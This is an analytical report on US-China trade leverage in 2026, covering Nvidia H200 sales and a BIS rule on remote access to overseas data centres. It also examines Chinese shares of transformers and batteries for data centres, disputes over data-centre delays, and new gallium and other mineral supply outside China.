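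Much of the obstacle to H200 sales in China came from Beijing, which had been blocking imports of the chip. In August it began to admit a limited number under case-by-case licences, so a Chinese company now needed American permission to buy the chip and Chinese permission to import it. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

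James thinks the chips came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made accelerators had already taken the domestic market. Beijing had a reason to help Chinese chipmakers do this, since they would lose the customers they needed to improve if the country's internet companies could fill their data centres with H200s. The internet companies evidently wanted the American chips, since they took them.

Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites as a reason to doubt the arrangement's future. Nvidia still had American approval but left Chinese data-centre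 sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

China probably did not use its minerals to obtain H200s, since it kept most of the chips out. It may have wanted something else, such as Nvidia's newest products or chipmaking tools, but the published terms did not relax controls on either. By the logic of Clayton and colleagues' model, keeping H200s out also weakened a future American threat, because China would lose little if Washington withdrew a chip it already did without.

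### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still use American chips without importing them by renting computing power in another country. In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this, which took effect on 19 November. Unusually, another department drafted it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also negotiating the truce with China, so the trade negotiators cannot have been surprised by the rule.

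Under the main test described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The test covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so it includes a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

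"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this figure for each chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. An operator that rents 500 H200s to Chinese companies in one building and 400 in a linked building is over the limit.

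The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A Malaysian operator might buy 2,000 chips for local customers, lose some of those customers and offer the spare capacity to a Chinese AI company. The operator would need a licence for that change of use, even if it bought the chips from someone else. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply.

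BIS also added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk that chips would end up in Chinese hands. Exports to qualifying companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge, so operators could face arguments over past business.

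The rule could matter much more to Chinese AI laboratories than the H200 sales did, because renting chips abroad let them avoid both the American export limits and Beijing's own import restrictions. How much computing power they lose will depend on how BIS handles the licence applications, just as the effect of a Chinese mineral rule depends on how MOFCOM handles them.

MOFCOM responded on 17 November, before the rule took effect. Its spokesperson said that the United States had arbitrarily interfered in trade between Chinese companies and other countries, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, as reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's own suspended Announcement No. 61 would also have controlled trade between other countries, so MOFCOM was objecting more to the use of such rules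 against China than to extraterritorial control in general.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The published results contain little about minerals or advanced chips. At the Beijing summit they set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce between the two countries, and the White House announced that China would buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year. The clearest progress on minerals came outside the formal results. Later in May, MOFCOM approved a new batch of indium phosphide exports after American officials and companies had raised the delays.

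The Washington summit produced the extension to 10 January. The leaders also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods on each side and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that MOFCOM described the extra two months as time to evaluate how the two sides were carrying out the deal. China's planned tariff cuts mostly concerned food and farm products. The article's summary of results does not mention rare earths, although the fall in magnet shipments had been in the news that week.

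Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new BIS rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Trump asked for more farm purchases. The United States also wanted China to ease its limits on rare earths. According to AsiaOne's report on the summit, China's official account did not mention rare earths, chip controls or the truce.

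Analysts disagreed about what these meetings achieved. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had gained room for manoeuvre, including an easing of the technology embargo, while strategically the United States had "gained nothing". Trivium China's Even Rogers Pay thought that keeping relations stable was a significant result in itself, given the pressures on Trump at home. Wang gives too little weight to the magnets that American factories received under the truce. The easing Wang mentions had also lost value by then, because Nvidia was no longer shipping the H200 and BIS was restricting overseas data centres.

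Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, described the slow deliveries as deliberate, saying the Chinese had learned that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Licensing suits this approach because MOFCOM can release a few months' supply at a time and wait to see what Washington does. Shen's comment does not show that MOFCOM deliberately delayed any particular shipment, but it is consistent with American complaints continuing even as magnet shipments recovered.

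### One American rule suspended, another tightened

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is good evidence of Chinese leverage. BIS had said the rule would stop blacklisted companies from using subsidiaries to get around American controls, and that problem remained after Busan. Yet the United States suspended the rule in direct exchange for the suspension of China's October controls, and the two suspensions have since had the same end date. China was also under pressure from the threatened 100 per cent tariff, so it is harder to say which side had more to lose if the talks failed.

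A year later, the same leverage did not stop BIS from restricting overseas data centres, even though China had its October rules ready to use and the truce was due to expire in less than two months. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but a week later it extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

Politics in Washington may explain part of the difference. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for chip sales to China, resigned in November over a personal scandal with alleged links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR. AsiaOne's report on the summit says the administration worked to close loopholes in its chip controls after his resignation, while members of both parties in Congress pressed for a tougher policy. Under that pressure, the administration may have accepted a risk of Chinese retaliation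 that it would have avoided a few months earlier.

The Affiliates Rule threatened companies in many industries, while the November rule mainly affects companies that rent hundreds of advanced chips at a time. China could reasonably decide that retaliating against the November rule was not worth losing lower tariffs and giving other countries a renewed incentive to replace its rare earths.

It is also too early to treat China's restraint as final. MOFCOM took two weeks to respond to an American blacklist in June, and ten days to respond to the Affiliates Rule in 2025. This time it had a reason to wait longer, because Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of CSIS said that the main issue was what each side would require to extend the truce past January, and that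 the talks could continue up to the deadline.

The truce expires more than five weeks before existing data centres need their licences. China can therefore ask for generous treatment of the licence applications as a condition of another extension, and BIS could provide that treatment without withdrawing the rule.

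## 2022 to 2026: Transformers, switchgear and batteries for data centres

Electrical equipment makes up less than 10 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, an analysis of customs data by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for trade protection. But the accelerators cannot run without that equipment. *Power Surge*, another chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2025 report to Congress, warns that China could use American dependence on it as leverage, as it has already done with minerals. The Commission rates the dependence as high for batteries and low-voltage transformers because China supplies over half of American imports of each.

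### From the transmission line to the chip

Transmission lines carry electricity at high voltage because this reduces the current, and a lower current heats the wires less. A 100-megawatt data centre draws about 420 amps from a 138,000-volt line. At 480 volts, a common voltage inside American buildings, it would need about 120,000 amps.

**Large power transformers** sit in a substation on or near the site and lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts or less. A transformer has copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which drives a current in the other winding. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data centre are roughly equal to megawatts.

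**Distribution transformers** lower the voltage again, close to the building. Many are "pad-mounted", meaning they sit in steel cabinets on concrete pads. A 100-megawatt site might need only one or two large power transformers, but would need at least 40 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA each.

**Switchgear** on both sides of these transformers divides the supply into separate circuits, so that a fault in one does not damage a transformer or shut down the whole site.

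**Uninterruptible power supplies** provide power in the seconds between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators. In a common design, a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, which keeps a battery charged, and an inverter turns the direct current back into alternating current. When the grid fails, the battery feeds the inverter without a break. Lead-acid batteries meet roughly 90 per cent of American demand for these systems, according to the Coalition. Many sealed lead-acid batteries use calcium instead of antimony, although the Coalition calls antimony irreplaceable.

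**Battery storage systems** are much larger lithium-ion installations that can run for hours. Operators use them to smooth sudden swings in power demand when thousands of accelerators start or stop at once. Operators can also use the batteries to take less power from the grid at busy times, and a utility may connect a data centre sooner if its operator promises to do that.

At the rack, power supplies produce direct current, usually at 54 volts, and converters, some with gallium nitride transistors, reduce the voltage to about one volt at the chip. Nvidia wants to distribute power inside data centres at 800 volts instead because, according to Golden's *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need more than 200 kilograms of copper bars. It would draw about 18,500 amps, compared with 1,250 amps at 800 volts.

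### Import shares and waiting times

China's share of American imports varies greatly by type of equipment. In the table below, the shares for 2024 come from the Commission, those for 2025 from the Coalition, and those for the year to June 2026 from *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026), an analysis by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy. Dashes mark gaps in the published figures.

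| Equipment | Imported share of US supply | China's share of US imports | Other main suppliers | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | about 80% | 10% (high-voltage, 2024) | South Korea, Mexico, Canada | 2½ to 5 years |
| Distribution transformers | – | 54% (low-voltage, 2024) | Mexico, Thailand, Japan | about 75 weeks (pad-mounted) |
| Switchgear | – | 6% (2025) | Mexico 40%, Canada 9%, Germany 6% | 45 to 80 weeks |
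| High-voltage circuit breakers | – | under 1% (year to June 2026) | South Korea, Mexico and Canada, 74% together | – |
| Rectifiers and inverters, as used in backup supplies | – | 33% and 29% (2024) | – | – |
| Lithium-ion batteries | about two-thirds of cells (2025) | 50% (year to June 2026) | South Korea 15%, Japan 13% | – |

The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports supply 80 per cent of large transformers, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. The other suppliers listed for distribution transformers are the largest in a customs heading that covers power converters and transformers of every size.

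That heading helps to explain why published figures for China's share of transformers range from 3 to 54 per cent. The Coalition counts everything under the heading and puts China's share at 10 per cent in 2025, down from 27 per cent in 2020. The Commission separates the categories and finds China strong in low-voltage units and weak in high-voltage ones. Rystad Energy's figure of 3 per cent for all transformers is more recent, so it reflects another year of tariffs. It probably also excludes converters and many small units. None of these categories covers only the equipment that data centres buy.

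Some Chinese transformers may also reach the United States through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, China's exports to Vietnam under the heading grew by $1.5 billion, and Vietnam's exports to the United States grew by nearly the same amount. The Coalition sees this as a sign of rerouting to avoid tariffs. The similar increases do not prove this, because Vietnamese factories have also expanded. Even if every transformer and converter from Vietnam had been Chinese, China's share for 2025 would rise only from 10 to about 16 per cent. Rerouting through Mexico seems unlikely for switchgear, because Mexico sent about 90 times as much to the United States as it bought from China.

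Sources also disagree about how much longer buyers now wait for large transformers. Delivery took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence firm cited in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. E&E News cites Wood Mackenzie's estimate that waits have doubled or tripled since 2019, to as long as four years. But Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, puts them at 128 to 144 weeks (29 to 33 months), hardly longer than Sightline's pre-2020 figure. The longest waits probably apply to the largest units, which few factories have room to build.

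Builders must order large transformers before construction starts, because a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. The problem is smaller for distribution transformers and switchgear. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* gives an average wait of 75 weeks for pad-mounted units, and reports that waits for the small transformers on utility poles had begun to shorten because utilities had stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023.

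### Where the figure of 8,000 transformers comes from

The United States reportedly imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Judging by these widely repeated numbers, the country depends on China for large transformers much more than the trade shares imply. Tom's Hardware took the numbers from a Bloomberg article of 1 April 2026, which cited Wood Mackenzie. The Coalition also credits Wood Mackenzie but says the importers were utilities.

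Most of these 8,000 units cannot have been very large transformers, so the count must include thousands of medium-sized ones. If each had a capacity of 100 MVA, together they could supply about 800 gigawatts, more than nine times the highest demand ever recorded in Texas. By the Coalition's figures, the United States bought $3.6 billion worth of Chinese goods under the whole transformer heading in 2025. Even if all of that had been spent on these units, they would have averaged $450,000 each, while a 100 MVA transformer costs several million dollars.

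The increase is still substantial, and data centres probably account for much of it. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, analyst Ben Boucher says utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the first Trump administration tried to ban their equipment in 2020, whereas data centres have bought Chinese units to shorten their waits. That casts doubt on the Coalition's description of the buyers as utilities, although the Coalition also reports that American utility executives visited a Chinese factory in January 2026 and found that about half the transformers there were bound for the United States.

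### Transformers have many makers

China could make the transformer shortage worse, but the available figures suggest that it could not cause a shortage on the scale of the 2025 magnet shortage. Wood Mackenzie estimates that American supply of power transformers in 2026 is 15 per cent below demand. If imports make up 80 per cent of that supply and China provides 10 per cent of the imports, about 8 per cent of the supply is Chinese. Losing it would raise the shortfall to about 22 per cent. If China provides only 3 per cent of the imports, as Rystad Energy more recently estimated, the shortfall would rise to 17 per cent.

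These averages understate the effect on data centres. The shortage is worst for transformers of 100 MVA or more, and Boucher says data centres have turned to Chinese manufacturers for these. Powell, in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions*, puts China's share of the world market at around 50 per cent. If China stopped exporting to everyone, buyers in Europe and Asia would join the Americans already queuing for South Korean and Japanese transformers.

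Those queues are long, but manufacturers are working through them. South Korea's Hyosung, which has a factory in the United States, announced contracts with two large American technology companies in September 2026. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Electric and the American company GE Vernova also make large transformers or other high-voltage equipment. A buyer with enough money can pay for an earlier place in the queue or use old equipment. Crusoe, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Texas, has used refurbished transformers from closed power stations.

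China has a stronger position in the special steel used for transformer cores. The steel's crystals are aligned so that it magnetises easily in one direction, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Golden reports that China makes 56 per cent of the world's supply. The only North American producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, can make 240,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the continent uses. But Nippon Steel in Japan and POSCO in South Korea also make it, and both countries already supply transformers to many American buyers. Steel is only one cause of delay. Some transformers are delayed by a wait for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through the casing, or for tap changers from the German manufacturer Reinhausen, which adjust the voltage. These have lead times of three to five years.

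Solid-state transformers could reduce the need for transformer steel but increase other kinds of dependence on China. They replace most of the steel and copper with fast electronic switches and can be up to 14 times smaller. Golden notes that they also need advanced magnets, of which China makes more than 85 per cent, and may need gallium. Silicon carbide can replace gallium nitride in the switches, but the transformers would still need the magnets.

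### Batteries have few sources of cells and cathodes

China's position in batteries is much stronger and depends on lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, the type of lithium-ion cell used in most large storage systems. A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium from one electrode, the cathode, to the other, the anode. In an LFP cell, the cathode is made of lithium iron phosphate, which contains no nickel or cobalt. LFP cells last longer than the main alternative, resist overheating and cost about 35 per cent less to make, so builders can pack many together safely and cheaply.

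American researchers developed LFP in the 1990s, but Chinese companies turned it into a large industry. According to the Coalition, factories in China now make more than 98 per cent of the world's LFP cells and 99 per cent of the cathode material, and no large producer of the material operates outside Chinese control. China's share of primary gallium is also 99 per cent.

China's share of finished batteries is lower and has been falling. It supplied 71 per cent of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in 2023, 69 per cent in 2024, 59 per cent in 2025 and 50 per cent in the year to June 2026. These figures include batteries for electric cars, without which the Commission's figure for 2024 is 61 per cent. The Commission also cites an S&P Global estimate that about half of American imports of storage systems and their components since 2021 came from China.

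About two-thirds of the battery cells that Americans installed in 2025 were imported. If 59 per cent of those imports were Chinese, a Chinese ban on exporting finished batteries would have removed about 39 per cent of supply. American cell plants, which were meant to replace these imports, had enough capacity to supply about a third of the domestic market. But if China had also banned exports of cathode material, companies making LFP cells in the United States, including South Korean ones, would have had no large source of cathodes.

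Manufacturers could replace LFP cells with nickel-based ones, which South Korean and Japanese companies know how to make. If LFP cells cost 35 per cent less than nickel-based ones, the switch would raise cell costs by about 54 per cent. Operators would also need more protection against fire. The switch would not end dependence on China, because Chinese companies refine 68 per cent of the world's nickel and 73 per cent of its cobalt, and make 92 per cent of battery anodes.

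China's leverage through batteries is also limited because, unlike transformers, they are not essential to every data centre on the grid. Some could open without a large battery system if the utility had enough spare power. Operators could also use gas turbines or generators to reduce their demand on the grid, although those have long waits too. Batteries already in service would keep working for years after a ban, so a Chinese restriction would have little immediate effect on existing data centres, but it would make new ones slower and more expensive to connect.

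### Are half of American data centres delayed?

On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg (2026) reported that almost half of the American data centres planned for that year were "expected to be delayed or canceled", and called the shortage of electrical equipment "one big reason". Tom's Hardware then ran a headline stating as fact that half of the planned projects "have been" delayed or cancelled.

The underlying data came from Sightline Climate (2026), which estimated in its announcement that 30 to 50 per cent of the world's new data-centre capacity for 2026 was unlikely to open by the end of the year. It counted at least 16 gigawatts in about 140 projects, of which about 5 gigawatts were under construction and 11 had only been announced. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) correctly reported this in February as a worldwide estimate of possible delays. Bloomberg used Sightline's count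 for the United States, which was about 12 gigawatts, with roughly a third under construction.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data-centre forecasts, disputed the claim in June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote that satellite images showed just two of the largest cloud companies building more than 5 gigawatts. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 per cent for North American data centres that such companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for those they rent. They argued that Sightline had counted too many speculative projects. For example, one company had announced a 5-gigawatt campus with its first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site.

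SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticise a rival's data, but its evidence on this point is better, because a satellite image of a building site is a more reliable guide to when a data centre will open than a press release. The two firms disagree more about which projects to count as planned than about the facts. Many announced projects will miss their dates, and most of those never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that delays were already common in 2025, when 26 per cent of the 110 projects Sightline tracked were late.

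It is unclear how much of the delay comes from equipment. Sightline also blames a lack of power and local opposition, and the cases that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe in detail have mixed causes:

- In New Jersey, late deliveries stretched the first phase of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius from four months to six. Installing the equipment then took several months more.
- In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific was late because of permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer added to the delay.
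- In New Mexico, SemiAnalysis expects an Oracle campus to open in 2029 because regulators have not approved the gas pipeline that it needs.

Equipment was the first cause of delay in only one of these projects, and the article links none of the three to a lack of Chinese parts. Three cases are too few to estimate the share of delays nationwide that equipment causes, but they make it hard to accept that it causes most of them.

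The largest companies avoid many of the shortages by ordering transformers and switchgear well before construction starts. Suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10 to 15 per cent in advance to hold a place in the queue, which puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American data-centre companies have quietly bought more from Chinese manufacturers, and that Elon Musk's company xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from Sieyuan. Chinese factories were therefore shortening the delays in 2026. This means that China's leverage depends on how many more projects would be late without Chinese equipment, rather than on how many are already late, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

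Shortages may matter more later in the decade. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), a study by the American research institute RAND, identifies the electrical equipment that AI data centres need and examines how weaknesses in its supply could affect the American grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030. It considers power from the public grid, from equipment on the customer's side of the meter, and from off-grid plants that provide "bridge power". RAND warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, and that difficulty in buying critical electrical equipment can delay efforts to add capacity. A developer that generates power on site can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but still needs transformers, switchgear and often batteries.

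### What China has restricted, and what more would cost it

China does not appear to have restricted exports of transformers or switchgear. It has restricted batteries and the technology for making them.

In October 2024 China used its export controls to cut off the American drone maker Skydio from batteries made by a Japanese company's Chinese subsidiary. The Commission attributes this to Skydio's sales to Taiwan's fire agency. Skydio had to supply one battery with each drone instead of three while it looked for another source. The measure targeted one company, but it shows that China can stop battery shipments from a foreign-owned factory on its territory.

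In July 2025 China's commerce ministry restricted exports of the technology for making lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathode material, much as China had done with magnet technology in 2023. Controls announced in October 2025 went further and would have required export licences for some batteries and cathode materials, but China suspended them before they took effect.

In late July 2026 the United States banned new imports of foreign-made power inverters, which gave MOFCOM an obvious occasion to restrict power equipment in return. China Daily's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026) reports that the ministry demanded an immediate end to the ban. But the countermeasures that China announced on 5 August did not restrict power equipment. Besides the controls on drone parts, they included action against American testing companies and an investigation into imported office printers, according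 to Global Times.

Withholding transformers from the United States would cost Chinese manufacturers little. China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026) reports that the leading companies get little of their revenue directly from the United States. Powell puts China's total transformer exports at 64.6 billion yuan ($9.3 billion) in 2025, up nearly 36 per cent, and says that many manufacturers have full order books through 2027. They could give an American customer's place in the queue to another buyer. They would lose more on units already under construction, because they build large transformers to order and a design for the American grid may not suit another country.

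A battery ban would cost China much more than a gallium ban, because its manufacturers would lose one of their most valuable markets. The United States imported about $20 billion worth of lithium-ion batteries in 2025, and China's 59 per cent share was worth about $12 billion. That is about 800 times the value of the gallium metal that the United States imports from all countries.

Those manufacturers would struggle to replace the sales at home. The Commission estimates that China's battery factories could make 2.5 times what the world needed in 2023. The Coalition cites a Bank of America estimate that profit margins on exported storage systems are three to five times those on domestic sales. If, for illustration, a company earns 2 per cent at home and 8 per cent abroad, moving $12 billion of exports to the home market would cut its profit on them from $960 million to $240 million. The real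 loss would probably be larger, because the extra batteries would push down Chinese prices.

Restricting only cathode material would harm China less than restricting finished batteries. Foreign battery factories would run short, and some of their customers would buy finished Chinese batteries instead. Chinese licences for indium phosphide gave Chinese laser makers a similar advantage. Cathodes are therefore a more likely target than batteries, as long as the United States keeps letting Chinese batteries in.

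### American limits on the same equipment

The United States has been making Chinese batteries more expensive and harder to use. On 1 January 2026 it raised one of its tariffs on Chinese batteries for uses other than cars from 7.5 to 25 per cent, and the administration has signalled plans to raise the combined rate to 48.4 per cent. A separate rule denies tax credits to new storage projects unless at least 60 per cent of the value of their battery materials comes from suppliers without prohibited foreign ties (mostly ties to China). That threshold rises every year. Developers can still use Chinese batteries if they give up the credits.

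These rules have moved battery assembly to the United States faster than cathode production. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a Kentucky car-battery plant to LFP storage cells, using technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL. General Motors has been importing CATL cells for an electric car despite total tariffs of about 80 per cent, because its American plant will not make LFP cells until 2027. Buyers' willingness to pay so much extra is good evidence that they lack alternatives.

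On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed an order that could go much further. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026) allows the Energy Secretary to block foreign-made grid equipment from suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of certain governments. It covers equipment such as substation transformers, high-voltage breakers, storage batteries, backup generators, and uninterruptible power supplies for critical infrastructure, but not equipment used only in local distribution. *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026) counts 24 countries whose suppliers the order could affect, but China is the only one that sells the American power industry a wide range of equipment.

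The order cites remote access as one of its reasons. Inverters, batteries and control systems contain software, and a supplier with a hidden way in could switch them off or damage the grid. American agencies announced in 2023 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American power companies, though China denies any malicious intent, as the American Security Project notes. A conventional transformer is mostly copper and steel, so the danger is mainly in its controls. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, argues for concentrating on such digital systems instead of treating every Chinese component as equally risky.

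The order bans no transactions until the Energy Department decides which are too dangerous, and the department's rules are due by 24 December. Trump's similar order of 2020 never took full effect. Wood Mackenzie says it is still unclear how the new order applies to equipment that serves data centres. According to Martin, the administration is also considering a separate ban on Chinese equipment inside them. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies supported the aim of securing the grid but thought rules based on geography, rather than on what the equipment does, would threaten investment.

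Rystad Energy expects the order to disrupt batteries much more than transformers or breakers, because most buyers of transformers and breakers have already switched to suppliers outside China. The order's effect depends heavily on how the department defines Chinese control. If the definition includes South Korean or Mexican factories that use Chinese components or capital, American buyers could lose their main alternatives along with the Chinese supply. The United States would then have caused much of the shortage that China could threaten to cause, about two weeks before the truce is due to expire.

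## 2025 to 2026: New supply outside China

China's export controls made minerals scarce abroad, which gave companies elsewhere a reason to produce their own. In the spring of 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical-mineral projects in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though they had paid out considerably less than they committed.

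By late 2026, supply outside China varied among the materials used in AI hardware. Refineries outside China had indium to spare, and a large gallium plant was under construction in Australia, but non-Chinese output of heavy rare earths was still tiny.

### Ore is more widely spread than refining

New refineries can reduce China's leverage only if other countries have the ore. Akimitsu checked whether they do by applying the concentration index to reserves as well as to production and refining. For every mineral with published reserves, reserves are the least concentrated of the three and refining is the most concentrated. Akimitsu therefore calls the concentration "built rather than geological", which means that governments can change it by paying for new plants.

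Rare earths follow this pattern. The first two rows below are calculated from the country totals in *Rare Earths*, a USGS summary (Johnston, 2026), and the third is Akimitsu's figure.

| Stage | China's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 52% | about 3,370 | 3.0 |
| Mining, 2025 | 69% | about 5,050 | 2.0 |
| Processing | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |

Brazil has about a quarter of the world's known rare earth reserves but mined 2,000 tonnes in 2025, out of 390,000 worldwide. Zinc ore, the main source of indium and an important source of germanium, is spread even more widely. China has about 20 per cent of zinc reserves, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), but produces about 70 per cent of the world's indium. Gallium has no published reserves because it occurs in bauxite everywhere.

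Akimitsu's argument is weaker for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, because the reserve totals consist mostly of lighter rare earths. The heavier ones are scarcer and concentrated in certain clays. China and Burma mine most of the world's yttrium. A country with plenty of rare-earth ore may therefore have very little of the elements that MOFCOM put under licence in April 2025.

### How much gallium one refinery could supply

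In July 2026 the aluminium company Alcoa committed to recovering gallium at its Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. The governments of Australia, Japan and the United States are helping to pay for the gallium plant. Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) puts the plant's planned capacity at 100 tonnes a year, about 10 per cent of world demand.

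A single refinery can produce this much because it processes so much ore. At the average of 50 grams of gallium per tonne of bauxite,

2,000,000 tonnes × 50 grams = 100 tonnes of gallium.

No plant recovers all of the metal. If Wagerup recovered a third of it, the refinery would have to process 6 million tonnes of average bauxite a year, which a large refinery can do in normal alumina production.

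Wagerup could replace 63 per cent of the 159 tonnes of gallium that China exported, net of imports, in 2022. This is a better comparison than American factory use, which was about 19 tonnes in 2025, or a fifth of what Wagerup could supply. Factory use leaves out the gallium in imported goods. Counting imported wafers, magnets and LEDs, CSIS estimates that the United States uses up to 200 tonnes a year.

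Other companies have announced smaller plants. Apart from the Wagerup entry, the figures below come from CSIS's 2025 brief.

| Project | Planned output (tonnes a year) | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Wagerup, Australia (Alcoa) | 100 | construction began in August 2026 |
| Greece (Metlen) | 50 | by 2027 |
| Quebec, Canada (Rio Tinto) | 40 | no date given |
| Stade, Germany | 40 | restart by 2027 |
| Kazakhstan | 15 | second half of 2026 |

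Together the five would produce 245 tonnes of gallium, about 50% more than China's net exports in 2022. If all of them opened as planned, buyers outside China could probably manage without Chinese gallium, unless their demand had grown a lot by then.

Such plans often slip. In August 2025, Alcoa and its Japanese partners wanted to decide on Wagerup by the end of that year and start production in 2026 (Automotive World, *Alcoa explores feasibility of gallium critical mineral production in Western Australia*). They did not break ground until August 2026 (Semiconductor Today, *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*).

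Old plants have not filled the gap either. Schnebele estimates that Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine together still have about 100 tonnes of annual capacity, but they produced no primary gallium in 2025 despite two years of high prices. In the USGS model of a Chinese cut-off, such plants made up much of the lost supply.

### Germanium and indium depend on zinc smelters

Belgium, Canada and Germany process or recycle germanium, and American companies recycle some for optical fibre and satellite solar cells. Most producers don't publish their output, so total supply can't be reliably compared with demand. European prices suggest that supply was still short in 2025. Tolcin reports that the price of germanium metal rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January to $5,380 in October.

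One American project shows how hard it is to add production. The metals company Nyrstar planned to spend $150 million on a gallium and germanium plant at its zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee. It suspended the plan indefinitely in October 2023 because of financing and engineering problems, according to CSIS. In August 2025 the US Energy Department announced $1 billion of funding for critical minerals, including money to recover by-products such as germanium at existing plants.

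Those existing plants are under financial strain. Smelters normally charge mining companies a fee for treating their ore, but Chinese smelters have expanded so fast that ore is scarce and fees for zinc have turned negative, the IEA reports. Smelters outside China increasingly depend on sales of by-products to stay open. If they close, their production of germanium and indium will end too.

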